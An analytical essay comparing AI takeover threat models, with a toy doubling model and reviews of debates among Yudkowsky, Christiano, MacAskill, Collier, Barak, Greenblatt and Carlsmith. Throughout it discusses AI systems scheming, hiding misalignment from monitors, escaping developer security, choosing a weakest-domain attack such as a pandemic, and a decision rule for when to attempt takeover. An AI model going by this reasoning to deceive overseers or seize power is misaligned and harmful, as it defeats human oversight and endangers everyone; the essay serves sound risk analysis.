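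A civilization with a large net capacity can still lose if the attack comes where it is weak. Suppose it would defeat 99% of attempts by hacking, 99% by persuasion and 60% by pandemic. The average is 86%, but an attacker that knows these rates will choose the pandemic and have a 40% chance of success. Spending more on computer security would raise the civilization's total strength without lowering that 40%.

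Each domain therefore needs its own comparison, and nobody can be sure the list of domains is complete. Demski argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any plan people can think of, so showing that people could survive one particular bioweapon proves little. This is a fair argument against relying on a short list of defences, but it cannot show that an unknown method exists, and it applies equally to a civilization with excellent defences and to one with none.

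A stronger reply to the weakest-domain objection is that success in one domain is usually not enough for a takeover. A pandemic might kill most people without giving the AI control of the world, because the AI would still need electricity, replacement chips and machines to maintain its hardware, and it would have to deal with the survivors. If a takeover needs four separate steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole plan has a 24% chance. The objection is therefore more serious when the outcome O is mass death than when it is takeover.

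The number of remaining steps can change over time. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 releases its weapons only after it has built its own factories and solar panels. By then it no longer needs people to keep it running, and it can kill them by exploiting a single gap in their defences against disease. An AI that still depended on human power-station workers could kill them in the same way, but it might soon shut down for lack of electricity.

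## Which comparison pessimists and optimists assume

Many disputes about AI risk, like the one between Buterin and Kokotajlo, come down to different assumptions about what an AI would have to defeat. The writers seldom state these assumptions, so readers have to infer them from definitions, examples and replies to critics.

### Two thresholds in one definition

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. On page 161 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define two periods, "Before" and "After". Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed".

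To kill everyone, an AI has to defeat a whole civilization. To keep its goals, it only has to defeat the people who train it, perhaps by pretending to have learned what they were teaching. Before therefore ends at whichever of these two thresholds is lower:

end of Before = min(C_trainers, C_civilization)

start of After = C_civilization

If fooling the trainers takes less capability than defeating the world, some systems will be in neither period.

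In his review of the book, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler quotes a longer passage that also takes the developer's security into account. According to the passage, engineers must align the AI while it is "small and weak" and "can't escape onto the internet" to improve itself. But the incidents of 2026 showed that an AI can escape long before After begins.

### If the thresholds are far apart

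The book argues that engineers can learn from failures only Before, but the AI's alignment has to hold After, when they will have no chance to correct it if it fails. This argument is simplest if an AI crosses the two thresholds at almost the same time.

Suppose instead that an AI can resist its trainers in 2027, but no AI can defeat the world until 2032. For five years, developers would have systems that they could not reliably correct but that other people could still stop. If one of these systems did something terrible, its developer could delete it and train a different one. The book's two periods leave little room for such serious but survivable failures.

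A wide gap could also make the problem harder. The last AI whose goals people could reliably set would be the one from 2027. If each system helped train the next and passed on its goals, the 2027 system's goals might have to hold through five years of growth instead of a few months. The gap would matter less if the developer trained each new model from scratch without help from the old one, because an old model's resistance does not prevent people from replacing it.

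The thresholds could also come in the opposite order. An AI with access to a biological laboratory might be able to kill everyone while its developers could still retrain it. They could correct any fault they found in testing, but the first one they missed might lead the AI to kill everyone.

All of these cases still involve a first critical try, because that depends only on the civilization threshold, so the main argument holds. But a system's ability to resist its trainers does not by itself end learning by trial and error.

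### Many systems and gradual progress

The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes aligning superintelligence as reliably getting useful work from it without causing a catastrophe, a description that mentions no opponent. Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that "After" begins when a superintelligence "or set of superintelligences" could kill everyone if they preferred to.

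With the added words, "After" begins earlier. It can start while the systems are still evenly matched, as soon as they have a coordination advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the change with Bob, a colleague who might be made dictator of a country. To test whether he would abuse his power, people first make him the mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could beat him up or refuse him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. The test is poor because Bob faces different opposition in the two positions, even though his abilities are the same.

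In an online discussion of the book in 2025, Yudkowsky complained that readers keep mistaking this argument for a claim about sudden jumps in capability or about a single dominant AI. He wants to distinguish between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if progress between the two is smooth, people still have to apply what they learned from the first kind to a situation where failure would kill them.

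Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, makes the same point with the example of a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day and so thinks the general can never stage a coup. The general will eventually have enough soldiers.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that gradual growth does not remove a threshold. But whether the ruler is mistaken depends on what happens to his own guard. If he has 10,000 guards and never recruits another, the general will match them after about 27 years. If he instead recruits two guards a day, the general falls further behind every day. If the new guards secretly take orders from the general, recruiting them brings the coup closer. So After might never arrive if the defenders grow quickly enough and stay loyal, but the definition doesn't determine whether they will.

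### Christiano's different opponent

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) addresses this question in reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt "coup" that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He also agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

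He objects to stories in which one AI invents nanotechnology and overwhelms everyone. He grants that this would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI today and failed to align it, but he expects people to have built many slightly weaker systems first. By the time an AI could win with nanotechnology, those systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have transformed human research and development.

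Christiano compares the AI with nanotechnology to humanity plus several generations of earlier AI, not to humanity today. Whether those earlier systems will side with people is an open question. If they do useful work for people, the AI with nanotechnology will face a much stronger civilization than today's. If they are misaligned, they may work together and use ordinary weapons to defeat people well before any system can design exotic ones.

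Yudkowsky often imagines that AI systems will hide their abilities until they are ready to attack, so people would never get their help. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that this training selects against systems that hold back. He argues that a system that could design nanotechnology would follow others that had done something slightly less impressive, so people would have already seen those abilities and used them.

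He applies similar reasoning to AI that improves itself. He expects self-improvement to look like ordinary research, with AI systems gradually taking over more of the work. An AI that could double the pace of AI research could presumably also greatly speed up alignment research. Aligned systems could demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up resources that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond to a developer that tried to take over the world in secret.

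Christiano's own time estimates raise a problem for this reply. He thinks AI will probably take years, or perhaps only months, to go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable. He expects less than a year between a world where AI only does research and one where killer robots are everywhere and AI controls everything. Even if AI research transformed what people could build, they might not have time to build it.

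### MacAskill and the overseers

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill complained mainly that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He breaks this period into steps. People first have to align or control a system somewhat below human level, then work with it to do the same for a human-level one, and so on upwards. Engels and colleagues modelled this nested oversight.

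So MacAskill relies less on the world being able to defeat a superintelligence than on overseers being able to keep up with it. He thinks progress could be very fast, but he does not expect it to be instant. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field would make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He puts the probability of a much larger acceleration at 10–20%. He estimates existential risk from AI at roughly 1–10%, which he considers enormously important, and he wants governments to be able to slow AI progress.

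Bensinger replied that people and AI systems below superhuman level would make almost no progress on alignment if companies kept racing. An AI too weak to notice that its goals conflict with people's is probably too weak to do alignment research properly, and one that can do the research may also be able to mislead the people who depend on it. In terms of net capacity, he expects the useful help (A) to be small until some of it changes sides and becomes S.

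MacAskill accepted that the help might not be enough, but asked how anyone could be so sure, when AI might do a lot of research and control measures might give people more time. His position seems stronger against a claim of near-certainty. But Bensinger only has to be right about the most important steps, because one failure near the top of the chain could undo all the successes below it.

Bensinger also dismissed the idea that good AI systems will counter bad ones, arguing that this happens only in stories about the future and never in anything people can observe. There is now some evidence against his claim. Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the attack on its servers, and Anthropic's partners used an unreleased model to fix flaws in their software. Neither example is very strong, because the first model helped only after the attack had ended and the second was not used against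 another AI.

MacAskill would even recruit misaligned AI to the defence. A misaligned system that disliked risk might prefer a reliable deal with people to a takeover attempt that could fail. Suppose a deal gives the system 10% of the resources it would gain by taking over, and a failed attempt gives it nothing. A system that only cares about its average gain would take the deal if its chance of taking over was below 10%. One that valued resources by their square root would take the deal if that chance was below about 32%.

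Either system would refuse the deal once it was almost certain to win, so the deal works only while someone other than the misaligned system is strong enough to make a takeover attempt risky. Bensinger adds that leaving people in control is also risky for the AI, because they might build a new system that threatens it. Even a cautious AI might therefore decide that taking over was safer.

### Collier and Harms

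Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) objected more directly to the book's assumption about the opposition a superintelligence would face. Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. But she thinks the case for certain extinction assumes, with little defense, that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other systems can neither monitor nor counter. In her view, continuous progress would give people more than one chance. Boaz Barak, who now works at OpenAI, likewise complained that the book leaves out people who use AI themselves.

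In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms of MIRI defends the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and argues that it doesn't matter whether there is one AI or many. He quotes a passage in which its authors say they could equally have described "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences" waiting for the day when an attack would succeed. He adds that other systems can monitor and counter an AI until it becomes smart enough to escape them. He reads the book as claiming that people will probably lack the techniques to control a sufficiently advanced misaligned AI, which he says is true more or less by the definition of "sufficient".

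Collier replied in the comments on his essay that she doubted every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She called takeover "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and whoever resists it, including people who have AI of their own. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI exceeds human experts but could not overthrow humanity alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people responded.

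Some of her doubts are about physical limits. Biologists had told her that the kind of engineering in such scenarios would need many real experiments, which take a long time to set up. If an AI has to run experiments for months, its opponents have more time to notice. She also asked why all the copies of Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, would stay loyal to one another.

Collier has the stronger argument here. If "superintelligence" means an AI that can defeat everyone, then building a misaligned one is fatal by definition, and the disagreement is then about whether a particular system meets the definition. If the word only means an AI much better than people at most intellectual tasks, somebody has to show that this would be enough to defeat the opposition it faced. Collier also credited Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research with pointing out that people will probably build superintelligence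 in a world quite unlike today's, after they have lived with very capable AI for some time.

Harms has a stronger argument about what people can learn from a failed takeover attempt. If a weaker AI tries to take over and loses, people gain useful information, but they still have no experience of an AI strong enough to win. He compares this to having only one chance to deflect an asteroid. Engineers may have built many spacecraft before, but if they miss, everyone dies.

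He also replies to people who expect governments to intervene in time. In the book, cautious officials might win the argument and halt work on a dangerous AI, but foreign spies could then steal a copy and more reckless people could run it. A government's caution helps only if everyone with a copy is also cautious, so the strength of a mobilised world may depend on its least careful member.

One of the other readers who commented on Harms's essay rejected the idea of a single decisive system. He compared AI to genetically engineered people who become a little more capable with every generation and gradually take over leading positions in companies and governments. They might at some point be able to seize power by force, but would probably never need to. Another reader replied that a critical try occurs when people could no longer contain a failure, however capable the system is. In this reader's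 view, anyone who denies that a critical try will happen has to believe that people could always contain a failure.

The genetic comparison points to a case that none of the four comparisons measures, in which people willingly hand over one responsibility after another and later find that they cannot take them back. They would have lost control without ever opposing the AI. If AI systems kept that control permanently, it would still be a takeover. A third reader suspected that resistance would become harder over time, because people already cite the stock market's dependence on AI as a reason not to restrict it.

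### The positions side by side

The table adds some of the writers from earlier sections.

| Author | Who acts | Who opposes | Does the opposition grow? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One superintelligence, or a set of them | Everyone on Earth | Not enough to matter | Building superintelligence with anything like current methods kills everyone |
| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of copies of human-level AI | Humanity without AI | No | AI no smarter than people could defeat all of them |
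| Kokotajlo | The leading companies' misaligned systems | People and any AI that still works for them | Too slowly, unless an aligned rival stays close behind | The AI wins if all the best systems are misaligned |
| Christiano | Many systems that gradually become more capable | People with AI-assisted research, governments, and AI trained to check other AI | Yes, though perhaps only for a few years | Takeover is a real danger, but probably not by one system far ahead of the rest |
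| MacAskill | Each new generation of AI | Overseers helped by the previous generation | Yes, at every step | Existential risk from AI is roughly 1–10% |
| Collier | Systems better than human experts | People and institutions, with AI of their own | Yes | Takeover is possible but far from certain |
| Aschenbrenner | One or more misaligned systems | Other AI systems and governments | Yes | Competition keeps misaligned systems in check |
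| Buterin | The strongest AI | People with slightly weaker AI and good physical defences | Yes, if they prepare | A sudden, clean victory is unlikely |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | An AI system | People who use AI | Yes | People can keep control of AI, as they do of other technology |

Pessimists mostly assume that the AI's opposition stays weak, while optimists mostly assume that it grows stronger along with the AI. The division is not strict, since the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares also consider rival AI systems. They count these systems among the attackers, because they expect sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate with each other and leave people out. To answer them, a critic has to show not only that there will be many AI systems, but also that some of them would help people, or at least refuse to help each other.

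Yudkowsky thinks advanced AIs could trust one another because they could read each other's code. Christiano expects the first powerful systems to be too messy for that, so they would have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do. His argument applies to the first few generations, and he accepts that reading code may matter in the long run.

Christiano and MacAskill are exceptions on the optimistic side, because much of their hope rests on overseers. Christiano proposes training one AI to find compelling objections to another's proposals. This checker only has to be the kind of system that training produces when the reward is for winning the argument, so it does not have to care about people. He says Yudkowsky's objection to this plan holds only if AI systems will cooperate against people and training on tasks people can verify will not prevent it.

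The plan still works only if people can recognise a good objection. Christiano expects them to be able to do so for a long time, because checking research is usually much easier than producing it. He also expects AI to become superhuman at research at about the same time as at persuasion, so a debate between two systems may still be useful when they can do valuable work. But an AI checker could win every argument in training and then stay silent on the one occasion when silence would let both systems take over. Training could not have corrected this, because no trial would have given the checker the same opportunity.

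## One AI system measured against four kinds of opposition

A short calculation can show how much depends on whether an AI's opposition grows. Its numbers are invented, so the dates below are illustrations and not forecasts. Let the system's capability be

A(t) = 2^(t/T)

where t is the number of months from today and T is the doubling time, here 4 months. Capability is then 1 today, 8 after a year and 64 after two years.

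The calculation uses the same units for every kind of opposition. The system prevails once it is m times as strong as its opposition, where m is the margin. The lag, d, is how many months the AI available to the opposition trails the system.

### Overseers, security and rivals

Suppose the overseers are as strong as the AI model they use for checking, and that this model is always 4 months old. The system is then 2^(4/4) = 2 times as strong as its overseers, and the ratio stays constant because both sides double every 4 months. If oversight fails at a ratio of 2, the system has already crossed the oversight threshold, but if it fails at 4, the system never will. With tools 3 months old, the ratio would be about 1.7, and oversight that fails at 2 would still work.

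If the developer's security stays at 8, the system passes it after 12 months. Doubling it to 16 would gain the developer only four more months, and each further doubling would gain another four. To stay ahead for good, the developer would have to double its security every four months.

A rival that is 4 months behind also leaves a ratio of 2. But permanently defeating a rival might take a margin of 10, and for that the leader would need a lead of

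T × log₂ 10 ≈ 13.3 months

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking by open-weight models, and a lag of that size would give a ratio of only 2 to 3.4. The same system could therefore be capable of fooling its overseers but far too weak to defeat its rivals.

### A civilization that grows too

For an AI-assisted civilization, the ratio is

A(t) / (H + s × A(t − d))

H is the strength of humanity without AI, here 1,000; s is the number of equally capable AI systems that reliably help people; and d is how far those systems lag behind the attacker. Systems that fail or change sides don't count towards s, so the denominator is a simple version of net capacity.

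Because A(t − d) equals A(t) × 2^(−d/T), dividing the top and bottom by A(t) gives

1 / (H/A(t) + s × 2^(−d/T))

As the system grows, H/A(t) shrinks towards zero and the ratio rises towards

2^(d/T) / s

It gets ever closer to this limit without reaching it. The system therefore crosses the civilization threshold eventually if 2^(d/T)/s is greater than the margin, and otherwise never. When it does cross, it does so at

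t = T × log₂( mH / (1 − m × s × 2^(−d/T)) )

With a margin of 1 and helpers 8 months behind, the results are as follows.

| Reliable helpers (s) | Months until the threshold, T = 4 | Months until the threshold, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 41.5 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 47.9 | 20.5 |
| 5 | Never | 21.0 |
| 16 | Never | Never |

When T is 4, the first helper delays the threshold by less than two months, while going from three helpers to five removes it. H, the value given to humanity without AI, has no effect on whether the system eventually wins. If H were a million instead of 1,000, a system that faced no AI helpers would still win, but it would need about 80 months instead of 40.

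If an AI system's capability keeps doubling, it will eventually overtake any fixed opposition, and making the opposition stronger only delays this. If the opposition also grows, the outcome depends on its lag, the growth rate and how much reliable help it has (s). Karnofsky's argument sets s at zero, Kokotajlo's scenario keeps it close to zero, and Buterin's reply assumes it is well above zero.

The claim of "always" holds only if growth continues. If growth stopped after three years, the system's capability would be 512, too little to defeat even humanity without AI in this example.

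### If progress speeds up

Halving T to 2 reverses several of these results. Overseers with a 4-month-old model face a ratio of 4, so oversight that fails at that ratio fails immediately. Fixed security worth 8 lasts 6 months. The five helpers, which were enough indefinitely when T was 4, fail after about 21 months, because being 8 months behind now means being 16 times weaker.

Five helpers are enough only while T stays above about 3.4 months, so a speed-up of about 16% in progress would defeat them.

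There is some evidence of a larger acceleration at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If T fell from 4 by a factor in that range, the five helpers would fail after 13 to 38 months.

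METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it was very unsure of that figure. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

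Faster progress would do less damage if it also shortened the lag. If T were 2 months and the helpers were 4 months behind instead of 8, five helpers would again be enough. The long-run outcome depends on d/T, the number of doublings by which the helpers trail. If T kept shrinking while the lag stayed at 8 months, as in the faster-than-exponential growth that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, no fixed number of helpers would be enough.

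### What the published doubling times measure

A doubling time of 4 months has some basis, because researchers have published similar figures for the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019.

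Recent progress has been faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used METR's data to calculate that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months on its own hacking tasks, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Progress is slower when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the time horizon under this condition had doubled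 about once a year since 2019 and was roughly three minutes for models like GPT-5.5.

The table puts each figure into the model as if it were the doubling time of power.

| What the researchers measured | T in months | Months that security worth 8 lasts | Helpers, 8 months behind, that are enough indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks since late 2024 (AISI, from METR's data) | 4.2 | 12.6 | 4 |
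| Hacking tasks, late 2024 to February 2026 (AISI) | 4.7 | 14.1 | 4 |
| Hacking tasks since 2024 (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 | 17.1 | 3 |
| Software tasks since 2019 (METR) | 6.4 | 19.3 | 3 |
| Questions answered without written reasoning, since 2019 | 12 | 36 | 2 |

But a system does not become twice as strong when its time horizon doubles. The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, and even difficulty does not rise by the same amount with each doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

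Time horizons also don't measure how well an AI performs against an opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its original tasks involved competing or cooperating with other agents. AISI's longer tests simulate attacks on small company networks that nobody is defending, and the AI starts with access to the network. AISI says its evidence does not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

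An opponent could greatly lower an AI's success rate even if the AI's abilities stayed the same. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, meaning that it succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of about that length. METR found that it always succeeded at roughly a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Defenders in a conflict would try to force the AI into the kind of task at which it always fails.

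A system with a 50% success rate is also unlikely to complete a plan with many steps. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that the 50% horizon does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, and the system succeeds at each half the time, the plan works about once in a thousand attempts. With 80% reliability per step, it works about once in nine. But a system that can retry each step without anyone noticing needs much less reliability.

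Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Using internal company data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would trail its benchmark performance by about 20 months if T is 4 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean T is longer for real work.

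OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that progress in real work is still fairly quick when measured at lower levels of reliability. In March, the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This means the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate had probably more than doubled in seven months.

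The newest models are also difficult to measure with existing tests. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process. METR's larger, more recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

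Most of these problems suggest that power grows more slowly than task length, but it could grow faster, because a developer that buys more chips can run more copies of each model. If capability doubled every 4 months, the number of copies doubled every 12, and power were the product of the two, power would double every 3 months. Five helpers would then fail after about 37 months, even if the number of copies on their side grew just as fast.

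### Faults in the model

In the model, success is certain above the margin and impossible below it. One could instead assume that a system r times as strong as its opposition succeeds with probability r/(1 + r), which is how Elo scores work if a 400-point lead means being ten times as strong. A ratio of 1 then gives a 50% chance. Against five helpers the ratio approaches 0.8, so the "never" in the table would become a chance of successful takeover that rises towards 44%. If a regulator considered a 1% chance too high, the system would cross the threshold after about 13 months. Keeping the chance below 1% permanently would take about 400 helpers.

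Capability also varies by task. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Suppose a takeover needs both hacking ability, which doubles every 4 months, and some other ability that doubles once a year. Against humanity without AI, the slower ability would delay crossing the threshold from about 40 months to about 120. If humanity had two helpers 8 months behind the system, the system would never cross it. But if hacking alone were enough, the slower ability wouldn't matter. And if the helpers were useless in one domain where a win would be decisive, s would be zero in that domain however many helpers there were, which is the weakest-domain objection again.

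The distinction changes the result for overseers too. If a system has to deceive them without writing down its reasoning, the relevant doubling time might be 12 months. Overseers with a 4-month-old model would then face a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2, and oversight that fails at 2 would still work. The ratio could be higher, though, because progress may come in jumps, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in mathematics without written reasoning.

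A margin of 1 assumes that attack and defence are equally easy. If an attacker needed only half its opponents' strength, the system would defeat humanity and its five helpers after 41.5 months instead of never. If the attacker needed five times their strength, even one helper would stop the system indefinitely. Without helpers, a margin of 5 would only delay the threshold from 39.9 to 49.2 months.

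The advantage might also change as both sides improve, as it did in Engels and colleagues' oversight games. Suppose the system's strength is A but the overseers' strength grows only as A^0.9. If the overseers' checking model is always 4 months older than the system, the ratio of the system's strength to theirs starts at about 1.9 and reaches 4 after 44 months. Oversight that fails at a ratio of 4 would then fail, even though the lag stayed at 4 months.

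Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the number of helpers stays the same while the attacker gets stronger. A more capable system might be better at hacking the helpers, persuading their operators to switch them off or making a deal with them. Suppose people start with five helpers and lose one each time A grows tenfold. By month 40 only two are left, and the system crosses the threshold after about 44 months instead of never. If each lost helper joins the attacker, it crosses after 39.9 months, the same as if people had never had AI help.

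People might also respond to a stronger system by building more helpers. With three helpers, the system would cross the threshold after 47.9 months. If the system made a clumsy, failed attempt in month 40 and people added two reliable helpers within the next seven months, it would never cross the threshold.

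## What can be learned between the first threshold and the last

The failed attempt in month 40 helps people only because they notice it, survive it and have time to respond. Whether real failures will be as useful depends on the order in which AI systems cross the danger thresholds and how much time passes between crossings.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes local from global vulnerability. People are locally vulnerable if a system could get its way against its developer without putting human control of the world at risk. For instance, it might manipulate its own training but be unable to escape. People are globally vulnerable if the same kind of failure has a real chance of permanently ending their control. While people are only locally vulnerable, they can study any failure they can see and correct its cause.

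What a developer can learn from a system's first escape depends on the order in which the system crosses the thresholds. OpenAI's agents defeated the company's security in July 2026 while writing openly about what they were doing, so investigators could reconstruct the attack. If a system could deceive its overseers before it could escape, its first escape might leave a false record or none. The developer might then fix the wrong fault or never learn that there was one.

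### Barak's many failures

In a 2025 online response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak writes that he expects people to have many chances to make AI safe before a failure could end the world, because models become more capable in steps and companies give them responsibility in steps. The book's online supplement imagines testing Bob as the mock dictator of a town before putting him in charge of a country. Barak replies that there will be a long series of Bobs, who start as interns and become junior workers, then managers, and perhaps one day real mayors. If they were misaligned, every one of them would have to hide it perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak thinks is very unlikely.

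If alignment methods fail to keep up, he expects the harm that AI causes to grow exponentially, as its capabilities have. He assumes METR's time horizons quadruple every year, so an AI would match a top hacker of 2025 well before it matched a top hacking team, and a team well before it matched the most capable state. If each step required a horizon 16 times as long, it would take two years, or 16 months if horizons doubled every 4 months.

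Barak also doubts that misaligned systems would all be patient. There will be many copies of each model and many companies with similar models, so even if each one correctly calculated whether to escape, some might get caught. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.5% chance of making an early attempt that people notice. If the chances are independent, the probability that people notice at least one attempt is 99%. But copies of one model tend to reason alike, so the true probability could be much closer to 0.5%.

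A system that waited to act would also have to care about its successors. A model that already ran a medium-sized company could start pursuing its own goals there, so it would keep hiding them only if it preferred that some later model take over the world. One reader replied that a moderately capable AI would see that causing moderate harm would only get it shut down, and that it would do better to stay quiet and pass on its goals through the training data it produced for the next model.

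Barak does not conclude from this that AI will be safe. He thinks humanity could get many warnings and waste them all. Several people in the discussion thought this was already happening, because companies were patching individual failures without dealing with the underlying problem.

### Systems that hide until they can win

Greenblatt agreed that people will probably be able to study scheming in advance. A system is scheming if it is misaligned and deliberately hides this from its overseers. But he described a case where studying it would be difficult. Suppose every schemer above capability X can hide reliably, schemers are willing to help one another, and they can take over together only at a much higher capability, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y.

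Schemers below X may be a poor guide to those above it, because they are the ones that get caught. Schemers just below X would be the most informative, but researchers would miss many of them and could not be sure what their methods had achieved. Suppose a model schemes in 10% of its runs and a monitor catches nine in ten of those runs, so the overseers see scheming in 9% of runs. After a new kind of training, they see it in 1%. Their records would look the same whether the true rate had fallen to about 1.1% or was still 10%, with the model now evading the monitor nine times out of ten.

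One of Barak's co-authors on scheming research expected something like this by default. As models got better at recognising tests, and companies trained them against whatever misbehaviour they saw, the observed rate of misbehaviour would fall towards zero and look like progress.

Greenblatt also mentioned that capable models are expensive to train, so researchers might have only a few different schemers to study, and that they might have very little time if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Researchers could try to create schemers whose goals conflict with those of other AIs, since such schemers would gain less from waiting and be more likely to take risks. He called his example relatively pessimistic, but not totally implausible.

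In Greenblatt's case, a wide gap between X and Y is dangerous. If Y is 16 times X and capability doubles every 4 months, people get 16 months of reassuring test results before a takeover becomes possible. The useful period for research comes before capability reaches X. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in 2025 that this period was running out, because models could already scheme but could not yet hide it completely.

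Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but he expected it to be fast. He did not expect any incident in which an AI schemed against the company that created it, took over its data centre or persuaded its leaders to trust it, and then did something further before being caught and shut down. If he expected several such incidents before the first successful takeover, he would think people had several chances to learn to control systems that powerful.

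Kokotajlo asked Barak for examples of failures similar enough to the fatal one that studying them would probably prevent it. Barak's main reply was that *AI 2027* moves too fast. He expects many companies to release models so often that each differs only slightly from the one before, and he hopes each will also be better aligned. Kokotajlo answered that tests will catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so the models might improve only in the ways that people can test.

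### Whether the lessons carry over

Most of the pessimists in this discussion accepted that people would learn something from smaller failures. Like Yudkowsky, they replied that those lessons would still have to hold for a system that could take over. Researchers cannot easily test beforehand whether they would hold, because a real opportunity to take over the world is hard to fake.

One participant compared the problem to a football team that has trained for months but never played a match. Barak rejected the comparison because he thinks AI has no single match day. In his view, companies already use models for real work, and each new problem will be only a little harder than those researchers have already dealt with. Researchers have to apply what they learned from the first *n* problems to the next one, and so on.

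Another participant pointed out that having to generalise does not make failure likely. A machine that works in America will usually work in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there. The pessimists have to show that the new conditions differ in a way that matters. One plausible difference is that a system's incentives change when it becomes able to win. But incentives can change gradually, and a system might try to win before it was sure of succeeding.

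### When a system would make an early attempt

Carlsmith examined these incentives in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He assumes that the system makes and follows plans, and that it cares about some outcome in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. A system that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year. A system that meets these conditions compares its best plan for taking over with its best alternative.

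Carlsmith's later version of the framework gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she would want the money if she had to live abroad under a false name, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

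For an AI system, let p be its own estimate of its chance of success and V the value it puts on having taken over. I is its dislike of what it would have to do along the way, F is the cost of failure, and B is the value of its best alternative. If it weighs these by their probabilities, it makes an attempt when

p(V − I) − (1 − p)F > B

or, equivalently, when

p > (B + F) / (V − I + F)

The value of waiting belongs in B, because behaving well now and leaving a takeover until later is one of the alternatives. Carlsmith doesn't list this value separately.

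Suppose V is 100 and both I and F are 20. The system then makes an attempt when p is above (B + 20)/100, so the threshold depends on what it expects to happen if it behaves.

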